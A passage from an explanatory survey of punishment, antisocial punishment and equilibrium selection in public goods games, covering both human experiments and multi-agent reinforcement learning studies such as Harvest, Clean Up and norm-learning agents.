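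In every city, students punished people who had contributed less than they had. Boston students spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing each group member who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. Each token spent took three from the person punished, so at that rate three full contributors would together take about 25 tokens from a complete free-rider, twice what she gained by not contributing.

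The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as fining someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. There was very little of it in some cities, while in others students punished such people as harshly as free-riders. The definition also covers free-riders who fine each other, so it is somewhat broader than punishment of cooperators. When fines were allowed, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative, and were lower where antisocial punishment was more common. In some cities, fines did not raise cooperation.

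Fines deter free-riding only when the expected fine for free-riding exceeds the expected fine for contributing by more than a player gains from free-riding. If that gain is 12 tokens, and free-riders lose 15 tokens to fines while contributors lose nothing, a player does better by contributing. If contributors lose 6 as well, the difference falls to 9, and she does better by free-riding. Consistent with this, fines did less to make low contributors give more in cities with more antisocial punishment (the correlation across cities was −0.87). But the study covered only 16 cities and did not control who punished whom, so other explanations remain possible. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people in some places may also feel less shame when others punish them for giving little.

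Revenge seems to be one motive for antisocial punishment. In the pooled data from all the cities, people did more of it after being fined in the previous round. They could only guess who had fined them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The first experiments had mostly taken place in societies where it was rare, so they gave too favourable a picture of the effects of fines.

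### Getting somebody to pay

Giving one player the job of punishing can stop players from waiting for each other to do it. In *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games*, groups with a single designated punisher cooperated about as much as groups in which everybody could punish, and earned more. But the designated player still needs a reason to punish. In a group of four, she could recover her cost from one round in which the free-riders fully reformed, while in a group of a hundred she would have to be unusually patient or public-spirited.

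Reputation can make punishment cheaper. In an experiment that Sigmund describes, each round of the public goods game was followed by rounds in which people could pay to help one another, knowing who had contributed. Refusing to help a free-rider punishes her and saves the refuser money. With this option, people still bought fines, but fewer of them, and aimed them more accurately at free-riders. They also contributed considerably more. This form of punishment requires everyone to know why someone refused. An observer who sees only the refusal may conclude that the refuser is selfish and refuse to help her in turn.

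A third approach is to pay for punishment in advance, as taxpayers fund a police force. Suppose each of the four players puts 2 tokens into a fund before knowing whether anyone will free-ride. A player who contributes to neither the public good nor the fund saves 14 tokens, but the other three have paid in 6, enough to take 18 from her. But everyone earns 30 tokens a round instead of 32, even when nobody free-rides. A player who contributes to the public good but not to the fund also saves 2 tokens, so the second-order problem returns.

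A shared punishment fund makes it easier to detect people who don't pay for punishment, since a missing payment is visible even when there is no free-rider to punish. When experimenters let people choose between pooled and individual punishment, pooled punishment became established only if it also applied to those who had not paid for it. Individual punishment lasted better than the experimenters had expected.

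### Punishing those who don't punish

Axelrod used the term metanorm for a rule that people should punish those who fail to punish. Somebody must then pay for this second punishment, and for a third if they don't, but the fines needed soon shrink to 1 token if each token spent on a fine takes 3 from the person fined. A player who skips a 5-token fine saves 5, so the threat of a 2-token fine, which would take 6 from her, is enough to deter her. The threat of a 1-token fine deters anyone from skipping the 2-token fine, and another 1-token fine backs up each one after that. The problem in Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, where every punishment needed a longer one to back it up, does not arise here, provided that people can see who failed to punish and always have another chance to fine them.

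That makes metanorms stable in theory. Sigmund explains why they may still erode when successful strategies spread through a population. If everybody contributes, a player who would never punish earns the same as one who would, so her type can become more common by chance. In the model in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a punisher earns what a plain cooperator in the same group earns, minus a fixed cost for each defector there, so the two earn the same only when there are no defectors. Eventually there may be too few punishers to deter anyone. Metanorms do not prevent this, because a failure to punish is visible only when there is somebody to punish.

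Punishment is also hard to start when punishers are rare. A lone punisher among three committed free-riders earns 8 tokens from the game and would need 15 to fine all three properly, which would leave her at −7. Each free-rider would lose 15 and still have 13. The experiments Sigmund reviewed in 2007 found no evidence that people punish non-punishers, though the later finding about pooled punishment suggests that people may accept a formal rule for punishing them.

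In some models, punishers can become established because players may opt out of the game for a modest, safe payoff. When free-riders are common, most players opt out. A small group of cooperators can then do better than those who stay out, and punishers can spread among the cooperators. But *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) showed that this result depends on which strategies the modeller allows. Earlier models had left out antisocial punishment, in which players punish cooperators. When it was included, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions.

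### Punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson compared several strategies in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues later wrote these strategies into instructions for language models in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025). A cooperator-punisher contributes and punishes defectors. An easy-going cooperator contributes but never punishes. A reluctant cooperator defects until someone punishes her, then contributes from then on. A moralist contributes and punishes defectors, non-punishers and those who don't punish non-punishers.

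Boyd and Richerson found two ways for punishment to sustain cooperation. In the first, a single punisher gains more from making others cooperate than she loses by punishing them. Punishers can then persist alongside reluctant cooperators, who contribute only to avoid punishment. In the calculations above, this condition is easy to meet with four players and hard to meet with a hundred. The second way relies on moralists, who punish both defectors and people who fail to punish. Moralists can be stable even in large groups, as long as being punished is worse than contributing and doing one's share of the punishing.

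That second condition does not require the enforced behaviour to be useful. Suppose the rule in the four-player game is that everybody must destroy 10 of her 20 tokens each round and nobody may contribute. A player who keeps her tokens gains 10, so a 4-token fine, which takes 12 from her, is enough to make her comply. The threat of a smaller fine makes the others pay their share of the cost. Each player is left with 10 tokens a round, so total welfare is 40, half of what it would be if nobody cooperated or punished. Even a player who thinks the rule is absurd does best to obey it and fine those who don't.

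In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, groups in 16 cities played only ten rounds with fines, under identical payoffs and rules for fining. Contributions held steady or rose in every city, but at very different levels. Groups that gave a lot or a little in the first of these rounds continued to do so.

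## Do reinforcement learners discover punishment and restraint on their own?

The people in those experiments only had to choose how much to contribute and how large each fine should be, and they knew what each choice would do. A reinforcement learner in a richer game has to learn how to move, what earns reward and how other agents respond, while also learning whether to cooperate.

### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

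These richer games are Markov games. In each state, every player picks an action, and the state and actions together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Players usually have to act after seeing only part of the state. A player's long-run payoff is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea of a social dilemma to such games. They take two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, and measure the long-run payoffs when policies from these sets meet. This gives values for T, R, P and S, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one state:

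- R > P and R > S
- 2R > T + S
- T > R (greed), P > S (fear), or both

Since fear alone is enough, the definition includes stag hunts, as Clifton's does.

Researchers sort policies into the two sets by measuring some behaviour, such as how often a player fires at a rival, and setting two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. Whether a game is a dilemma therefore depends partly on which policies the researcher chose to compare.

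In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) define social dilemmas for larger groups by comparing what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. A player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when only that player cooperates. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. They call a dilemma intertemporal if the policy that earns most over the next few steps is always a defecting one.

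### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind built two such games on a grid. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a delay. A player can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Frequent firing therefore counts as defection rather than punishment.

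In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection, and beam use isn't part of the measure.

The agents used deep Q-networks, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. After 40 million steps, agents in Gathering fired most where apples were scarce and hits removed a rival for a long time, and least where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, the two wolves shared more captures when the bonus and the capture distance were larger. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

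When the researchers matched the trained policies against each other, both games produced prisoner's dilemmas, although Wolfpack produced other kinds of dilemma at some settings. Giving the agents larger neural networks increased defection in Gathering but reduced it in Wolfpack, a difference one would not expect from the payoffs alone. In Gathering, defecting is the harder skill, because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, while a peaceful agent can mostly ignore the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder, because the wolves have to coordinate. A single-move game doesn't capture this difference in difficulty, since both of its moves are equally easy to make.

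### Why independent learners tend to defect

In Harvest, the best-known of these games, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as "the commons game". At each step, an apple has a 0.1 chance of regrowing in an empty spot with more than four apples nearby. The chance is 0.01 with one or two apples nearby, and with none, no apple regrows there until the game resets.

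Suppose that leaving an apple uneaten would produce three extra apples 100 steps later. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Perolat and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away is worth 37% of an immediate one. A lone harvester would therefore value the three later apples at 1.1 apples now, slightly more than the one in front of it. If twelve agents share the three apples equally, each values its share at only 0.09, so eating the apple now is worth about eleven times as much to it as waiting.

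In training, a single agent on a small map learned a nearly optimal, sustainable way of harvesting, while groups of agents stripped the map of resources.

Restraint is even harder for an agent to discover when its partners are still learning, because the agent may stop trying it before they learn to respond.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher γ, which gives future rewards more weight, defected more readily in both of their games, so short-sightedness alone does not seem to explain the defection. Their explanation for Gathering is that an agent takes time to aim and fire at a rival now so that it can eat undisturbed later. Giving the future more weight therefore helps cooperation only when cooperating leads to greater rewards later.

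Punishment is harder to learn than restraint. These algorithms typically credit an action only with rewards from the same episode, the stretch of play before the game resets. A target that learns to avoid fines may change its behaviour only over many episodes, so the punisher's algorithm doesn't credit the fine with that change. A fine could pay off within an episode if the target already responded to fines, but targets have no reason to learn this until somebody fines them regularly. (Learning-aware agents, which take account of how their actions affect a partner's learning, are one attempt to solve this.)

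### What the beam did in Harvest

Perolat and colleagues gave the agents in Harvest a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. A hit didn't directly change the reward of the shooter or the target, but the shooter lost time for eating, and the target couldn't eat while it was out. Each agent learned independently from the reward for its own apples. The group went through three phases.

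For about 900 episodes the apples stayed plentiful because the agents were still poor at finding them. The agents soon stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at harvesting that, at the worst point, they had eaten all the apples by about halfway through each episode and collected fewer than half as many as when they moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered because the agents had started firing a beam at each other. At first they fired only when apples were very scarce, but later they also fired when there were more. Because some agents were always out of the game, fewer were eating at any one time, and the apples lasted. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents exhausted the apples much more often.

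The agents fired to keep rivals away so that they could eat more of the apples, which gave them as much reason to fire at a careful harvester as at a greedy one. This was therefore not punishment in the sense of the earlier experiments. An agent that used the beam earned more than one that did not, however many others used it, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to fire. But the group as a whole would have earned the most if seven agents had not fired.

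Some agents learned restraint from reward alone, but they did so by excluding others, and the gains went mainly to them. When only one of twelve agents could use the beam, it guarded a small territory and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven mostly exhausted the rest of the map. The armed agent had a reason to leave apples uneaten because it would be the one to eat what grew back. In another setting, every agent had a beam and the maps had walled regions with a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the harvest for a long time.

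### Agents that feel something like guilt or envy

Hughes and colleagues replaced the removal beam with a fine. A successful shot reduced the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, a far higher ratio than the three-to-one fines in most human experiments. They tested the fine in Harvest and in a new game, Clean Up, with five agents in each.

Clean Up is a public goods game in which agents contribute by cleaning. Apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows their growth. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples can grow. Some agent has to leave the field to clean the water, which earns no direct reward, while the others can stay and eat the apples.

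Ordinary reinforcement learners failed to reach a good outcome in either game, despite the cheap fines. Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents were trying to maximise, using a model of human fairness that Fehr and Schmidt had published in 1999. An agent subtracts two penalties from its own reward. One grows with how far others are ahead of it, which they compare to envy, and the other with how far it is ahead of others, which they compare to guilt:

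subjective reward of *i* = *r*ᵢ − (envy weight)/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*m*ⱼ − *m*ᵢ, 0) − (guilt weight)/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ, 0)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward the agent has just received, *N* is the number of agents, and *m* is a running total of an agent's rewards that gives older rewards progressively less weight. The sums run over all the other agents. The running total is necessary because agents eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single instant would mean little. The best results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05.

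Envy can make fining worthwhile. Suppose an agent with only an envy penalty has a running total of 4, one rival has 12 and the other three agents have 2 each. The agent's penalty at that step is 5/4 × 8, or 10. If it fines the rival, the rival's total drops to −38 and nobody is ahead of the agent. The agent loses 1 by fining but removes the penalty of 10, so it benefits immediately, even if the rival never changes its behavior.

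In Harvest, envy greatly increased the number of apples the group collected, and one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. But the group lost a huge part of its gains to fines, as human groups often do at first, so the apple count alone greatly overstates how well the method worked. Guilt helped only a little, because the harm done by taking an apple depends on the exact arrangement of the others, which changes quickly.

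In Clean Up the results were reversed. With guilt, two of the five agents consistently cleaned, and the group did well without losing anything to fines. With envy, the group did no better than ordinary learners. Hughes and colleagues' explanation is that an over-harvester can avoid fines by stopping, whereas a fined free-rider in Clean Up still has to discover that cleaning would help. However, guilt worked only when almost all the agents felt it, because selfish agents easily exploited a few guilty ones.

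When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Clean Up and the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefits disappeared. This supports the idea that the agents had difficulty connecting their actions with distant consequences, and that the penalties helped because they were immediate.

The envious agents learned from experience when and where to fine, but the researchers had given them the motive. Fehr and Gächter similarly argue that people punish partly out of anger. The agents also needed to see everyone's recent rewards, which may not be possible when agents work for different owners.

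### Paying agents to punish defectors

Reputation is another possible motive. A selfish agent might give up some reward to punish if others then preferred it as a partner. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested this with five deep Q-learning agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each version was run 20 times, with 2,000 episodes of ten rounds per run.

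Depending on the version, agents could punish their own partner after each round (direct punishment), an agent in another pair (third-party punishment), or both. In half of the versions, agents also chose their partners based on public reputations. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.

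Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3, but the environment gave the punisher a bonus for punishing a defector. When the bonus was 7, leaving the punisher 3 worse off, no population learned to punish or cooperate, even where agents could choose partners by reputation. When the bonus was 12, leaving the punisher 2 better off, every population learned to cooperate.

The failure with the smaller bounty is less surprising given that each fine took as much reward from the punisher as from the target, a much worse ratio for the punisher than in the human experiments. But a better ratio is not enough on its own, since the ordinary learners in Hughes and colleagues' games still did badly when a fine took fifty times as much from the target as from the punisher.

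With the larger bounty, third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both kinds of punishment produced the most cooperation, and the fastest. But total reward was highest with direct punishment and partner choice, and lowest with both kinds of punishment.

The reason is that agents with third-party punishment never fully stopped punishing cooperators. Punishing a defector reduced the population's total reward by only 1, since the bounty covered most of the loss, whereas punishing a cooperator reduced it by 13. Agents with direct punishment also made this mistake often at first, and cooperation did not rise sharply until about episode 350. But the long period of defection gave them plenty of practice in telling which agents they gained by punishing, and they eventually learned to punish only defectors.

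These totals make punishment in general look better than it is, because the bounty comes from outside the group. If the members had to fund it themselves, each punishment would lower their total by 13. The environment also decided who deserved punishment, so agents did not have to work out a norm themselves, which they must do in experiments on learning norms from public sanctions.

### When punishment comes with cooperation

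*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In every round, each cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours, which reduced each defector's payoff by *p* and the cooperator's own by *c* per defector punished. Agents learned only whether to cooperate, based on how many in their neighbourhood had cooperated. They had no choice about punishing, so a cooperator could not become a second-order free-rider by leaving punishment to others.

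The dilemma was mild. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0, while defecting against a cooperator paid 1.1 and cooperating with a defector paid −0.1. Once the expected punishments and costs are included, each agent faces these average payoffs from a neighbour:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −0.1 − 0.2*c* |
| **Defect** | 1.1 − 0.2*p* | 0 |

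If *p* is below 0.5, defecting still has the higher payoff whatever the neighbour does, and the rule just lowers the payoff from cooperating. If *p* is above 0.5, defecting against a cooperator no longer has the higher payoff, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

The simulations fit this picture fairly well. Without any punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated. When punishers gave up little of their own payoff, cooperation rose smoothly as *p* increased. When they gave up a lot, weak punishment left almost everyone defecting, which was worse than no punishment. With *c* at 0.4, cooperation died out when *p* was 0.62 but became widespread when *p* was 0.63.

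In the high-cost cases, the outcome could also depend on history. Zhao and colleagues held *p* at 1, gradually raised the cost from 0 to 1, and then lowered it again. Over part of that range, the amount of cooperation depended on whether the cost was rising or falling. In that same part, cooperation could spread in one run and disappear in another with identical settings.

The difference depended on whether clusters of cooperators formed early. Agents learned to cooperate if at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood (including themselves) had cooperated, and to defect otherwise. Small clusters could survive and grow under this rule, but an isolated cooperator soon switched to defecting. A single successful run can therefore be misleading, because the same punishment may fail in the next one. Weakening the punishment slightly can also have a large effect, which strengthening it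 again may not undo.

### A built-in detector of defection

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces APC, which has separate parts for recognising defection and deciding how to respond to it.

The first part is a neural network that learns which of another agent's possible actions would most reduce the reward of the agent using it. It assigns higher probabilities to more harmful actions. If there are eight possible actions, any action with a probability above one eighth counts as a defection. The designers train this detector first, then leave it unchanged while the agent learns how to play.

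The second part sets the punishment. The most harmful action receives the full fine, and milder defections receive proportionally less. In a public goods game, for example, agents gave the full fine for contributing nothing, about 70 to 80% of it for very small contributions, and no fine for contributing fully. An agent starts by punishing every defection it detects. If the other agent does not defect less over successive periods, the punisher fines it less often, to avoid losing payoff on fines that would achieve nothing.

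Tang and colleagues argue mathematically that APC leads to cooperation in a five-player public goods game with a multiplier of 3. A player who contributes 1 token gets back 0.6, losing 0.4. If the other four players each fine a free-rider more than 0.1, contributing earns more than free-riding. This is correct, but it assumes that the other four will punish. In the simulations, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, even when an agent had to pay 1.4 to impose a full fine of 0.3. A payoff-maximising agent with a choice would have little reason to impose such fines. APC agents impose them because a fixed rule decides whether they punish, and the learned policy controls only their ordinary moves.

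They also tested APC in four sequential social dilemmas. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. In a snowdrift game, four agents share the benefit when one of them clears snow. The third game is a stag hunt for four agents. In the fourth, Foraging, some of the twelve agents can pick forbidden berries, which permanently reduces the value of the ordinary ones.

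The researchers compared APC with seven other methods. These included ordinary learners with a punishing action, agents that learned punishment through a separate network, agents that received artificial rewards for punishing, and D3C, in which agents learn to mix their rewards. APC did best in all four games. D3C came closest in the first three but did worse than the ordinary learners in the fourth, Foraging. In the Coin Game, both agents trained with one of the artificial-reward methods learned to punish every action and stopped collecting coins.

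Tang and colleagues also removed parts of APC to see which ones mattered. The scores are the group's total reward from the game:

| | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained detector | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Punishes every defection it detects | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the detector. The adaptive rule about how often to punish makes almost no difference when all the agents use APC, because they soon stop defecting. The rule helps against partners that never change, because an agent without it keeps giving up reward to impose fines that have no effect.

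The scores leave out the fines and the reward agents gave up to impose them, so they slightly overstate welfare if any punishment continues. A more basic concern is that the detector defines defection as whatever harms its owner. In these games, that is mostly the same as what harms the group, but when two agents want the same apple, the one that misses out could classify the other's fair move as a defection.

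Tang and colleagues also did not test APC on Clean Up or Harvest, so it is not known to handle the difficulty that envious agents failed to overcome in Clean Up. Their snowdrift game comes closest, but an agent that clears a pile of snow loses 4 and immediately gains 6, so it can discover by accident that contributing is worthwhile, even without fines. In Clean Up, an agent gets no immediate reward for cleaning and has to return to the field to eat any resulting apples that the others have left.

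## When several stable outcomes exist, which one does a group of learners reach?

Patience and fines can make cooperation stable, but they usually leave universal defection stable too, along with many outcomes in between. Equilibrium selection is the process by which players come to play one of several equilibria. Each learner adjusts to what the others seem to be doing, so no single learner chooses the equilibrium, and the outcome depends heavily on what they expect of each other at the start.

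### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) compares equilibria in two ways. One is payoff dominance, where an equilibrium dominates another if every player gets a higher payoff in it. In Skyrms's stag hunt, each player gets 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, so hunting stag together payoff-dominates hunting hare.

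Risk dominance accounts for how much a player would lose by being wrong about the partner. In a two-player game, one equilibrium risk-dominates another if the product of the losses each player would suffer by abandoning it alone is larger. In Skyrms's game, a hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt loses 1, so the product is 1. A hunter who goes for stag while the other hunts hare loses 3, so the product is 9, and hare is risk-dominant. More simply, when both players face the same payoffs, the risk-dominant action is the one a player would choose if she thought the partner equally likely to take either action. Stag would then earn her 2 on average and hare 3.

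If a joint hunt yields 10 instead of 4, stag yields 5 on average and is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In the version Clifton uses, a joint hunt yields 3 and a failed one yields 0, while hare yields 2 if the partner goes for stag and 1 otherwise. Both actions average 1.5, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. Two experiments that both use a "stag hunt" can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

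With Skyrms's payoffs, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when δ exceeds 1/2, but Trigger is risk-dominant only when δ exceeds 2/3.

### How confident each player has to be

Suppose a joint hunt pays each hunter 10, a hare pays 3 and a failed hunt pays 0. With two players, going for stag is worthwhile if the chance that the partner does so is above 30%. If *n* players must all take part, and each of the others joins independently with probability *p*, the hunt succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ⁻¹. A player should then go for stag only if

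10 × *p*ⁿ⁻¹ > 3, which means *p* > 0.3^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The required confidence in each other player rises quickly with the size of the group:

| Players | Joint hunt pays 10, hare 3 | Joint hunt pays 20, hare 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | 67% | 84% |
| 10 | 87% | 94% |

In a group of ten, if each of a member's nine partners turns up 90% of the time, all nine turn up only 39% of the time. That probability is high enough for the first set of payoffs but far too low for the second.

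These figures assume that all four hunters are needed to catch the stag and that players expect the others to choose independently. If three hunters are enough, the required confidence drops from 67% to 36%. If players instead expect the others to act alike, for instance because they all heard the same announcement, a 30% chance that everybody joins is enough at any group size. Public signals can therefore help large groups a great deal, even when nobody can enforce a promise.

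A similar calculation applies to the four-player public goods game. Let δ be 0.8, and suppose each of the other players either plays grim trigger or never contributes. A player who starts by contributing gives up 12 tokens in the first round whatever the others do. If all three play grim trigger, she gains 12 tokens in each later round, or 48 in total over an average of four later rounds. Contributing pays if the chance that all three play grim trigger is above a quarter, or 63% for each of them. With the same multiplier, the required chance for each other player is 8% in a two-player group and 89% in a ten-player group. Yet δ is well above the threshold for stable cooperation in all three cases. This fits Martínez-Martínez and Normann's explanation of why people cooperated less in larger groups.

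Reinforcement learners face this problem at the start of training, when they all act roughly at random. Suppose hunting stag earns 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while hunting hare earns 3. In a pair, stag succeeds half the time and earns 5 on average, so a learner learns to hunt stag. In a group of four, the other three all choose stag only one time in eight, so stag earns 1.25 on average and the learner switches to hare before its partners have had a chance to improve. Researchers use the term "start-up problem" for the difficulty of beginning joint work when partners may not take part.

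### What people do

The best-known evidence on people comes from minimum-effort games, which are stag hunts with more than two levels of effort. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had each player choose a number from 1 to 7. In dollars, a player earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone chose) − 0.10 × (own number).

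If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Any number that all players choose is an equilibrium, because a player who alone goes higher or lower loses 10 cents per step. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

In groups of 14 to 16 people, many began with high numbers, but the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs who kept playing together reached 7. Choosing one number higher raises a player's expected payoff only if the chance that everyone else chooses at least that high is above one half. This requires 50% confidence in a single partner, but about 95% confidence in each of 15 others. The people in the large groups had nothing to gain by exploiting anyone and still ended at the worst equilibrium, so a group of learning agents that does the same has not necessarily learned to be selfish.

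### Why small errors can favour the safer outcome

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Peyton Young, 1993) study what happens over very long periods if players usually do what is best given recent play but occasionally make a mistake. Both show that in two-player games with two actions and two stable equilibria, the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium as mistakes become very rare.

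Suppose 100 people meet in pairs to play Skyrms's stag hunt, where hunting stag is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the others do it. If everyone hunts stag, about 25 simultaneous mistakes are enough to make hare the better choice for the rest. If everyone hunts hare, it takes about 75 to make stag the better choice. When mistakes happen at a small rate ε, the probabilities of these two shifts are roughly proportional to ε²⁵ and ε⁷⁵, so the shift to hare is far more likely. If a joint hunt is worth 10, it takes about 70 mistakes to shift the group to hare and about 30 to shift it to stag, so the same errors favour stag.

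Reaching this long run can take a very long time. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that 25 of 100 players make a mistake in the same round is about 1 in 10²⁷. Any training run would end long before that, in whichever equilibrium its early rounds led to. The result applies more readily to small groups, where a few mistakes are enough to move everyone to another equilibrium.

### Learning what the group punishes

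One way to solve the start-up problem is to make early agreement reinforce itself, even when that agreement is accidental. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces an agent that does this, the Classifier Norm Model. In the paper's games, agents can zap one another with a short-range beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50. A second hit while the mark remains deducts 10 points from the target and removes it for 25 steps.

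The method has four steps:

1. *A public record.* Whenever one agent is in range to zap another, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent can read the whole record, but not the others' rewards or policies.
2. *A classifier.* Each agent trains its own neural network to predict, from a single image, the probability Ψ that an agent in that position would zap. With *z* equal to 1 if a zap followed and 0 if not, training minimises −*z* log Ψ − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ), which penalises confident wrong predictions most.
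3. *A bonus for punishing with the group.* An agent that zaps when its classifier puts the probability at one half or more receives a bonus. One that zaps when the classifier puts it lower pays a penalty twice as large. Holding fire earns nothing either way.
4. *Ordinary reinforcement learning.* The agent maximises its reward from the game plus these bonuses. It learns to punish what the others punish, and to avoid being punished itself.

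The bonus gives agents a motive to punish that the game itself lacks, as the envy penalty and the bounty did in earlier experiments. But Vinitsky and colleagues let the group's own early behaviour, which is close to random, define what counts as a violation, instead of telling the agents whom to punish.

The agents played two games that combine a start-up problem with free-riding. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a map with 384 sites for red, green or blue berries. An agent can replant a site in another colour, but this takes time it could spend eating. Berries of a colour grow faster when more sites have that colour. Each berry is worth 1 point, except that half the agents get 2 for red and the other half get 2 for green. The second game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the agents clean much more of one kind than of the other, and cleaning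 both equally is no better than cleaning neither.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and tends to turn grey if it only eats. This helps the classifier a lot, because a single image shows who has been free-riding and who has been working towards a different goal. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the method can learn only norms about behaviour that leaves a visible trace.

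### What the groups settled on

Over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, groups with the classifier concentrated more on one colour than ordinary learners did, and earned more even after losses from being zapped. On average, the leading colour took up more than half the sites, which is a modest degree of agreement. Under the game's growth rule, a map that is half one colour and a quarter each of the others produces only an eighth more berries than an even mix, while a map of a single colour produces three times as many as an even mix. Runs also varied widely, and only some came close to a single colour.

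In ten runs of the modified Clean Up, the groups learned to concentrate on one kind of pollution, and their rewards rose considerably. The number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the agents did not achieve these gains by fighting less, but by changing whom they zapped. In Allelopathic Harvest, Vinitsky and colleagues checked whether agents who free-rode or planted the second most common colour were more likely to be zapped than those planting the most common one. Such a difference would give each agent a reason to join the majority.

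Some groups settled on blue, the colour nobody preferred, though Vinitsky and colleagues don't report how many runs ended this way. If agents happen to plant a little more blue early on and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the bonuses strengthen the pattern until it is stable.

The rules of the game allow a rough estimate of how bad this is, if we assume that agents eat whatever berries grow. An all-blue map yields 1 point per berry, while an all-red or all-green one yields 1.5 on average. An even mix yields about 1.33 per berry but produces a third as many berries as a single-colour map. A group that settles on blue therefore gets about two thirds of the points it could have had, but more than twice what it would get with no agreement. Each agent has good reason to keep to the blue norm while the others do. Agents that prefer green would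 not gain from a switch to red, since they get 1 point for either colour.

Three further tests in Clean Up, with ten runs each, showed which parts of the design mattered:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout | Rewards rise sharply at first, then fall away |
| Agents learn only from zaps they witness | Better than ordinary learners, worse than with the public record |
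| Bonus and penalty are equal, both 0.9 | Slightly lower rewards, still better than ordinary learners |

The normal version stops training the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two reasons this helps. Agents may start cooperating before the others have stopped zapping them, so a classifier still in training would learn to label cooperation as disapproved. Or, once nobody free-rides, the classifier may get no more examples of free-riding and stop labeling it as disapproved. The second problem would resemble how metanorms can erode when no defectors are left to punish. But stopping training early also fixes what the group counts as a violation, which makes a poor norm harder to correct later.

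### Methods that aim for high welfare

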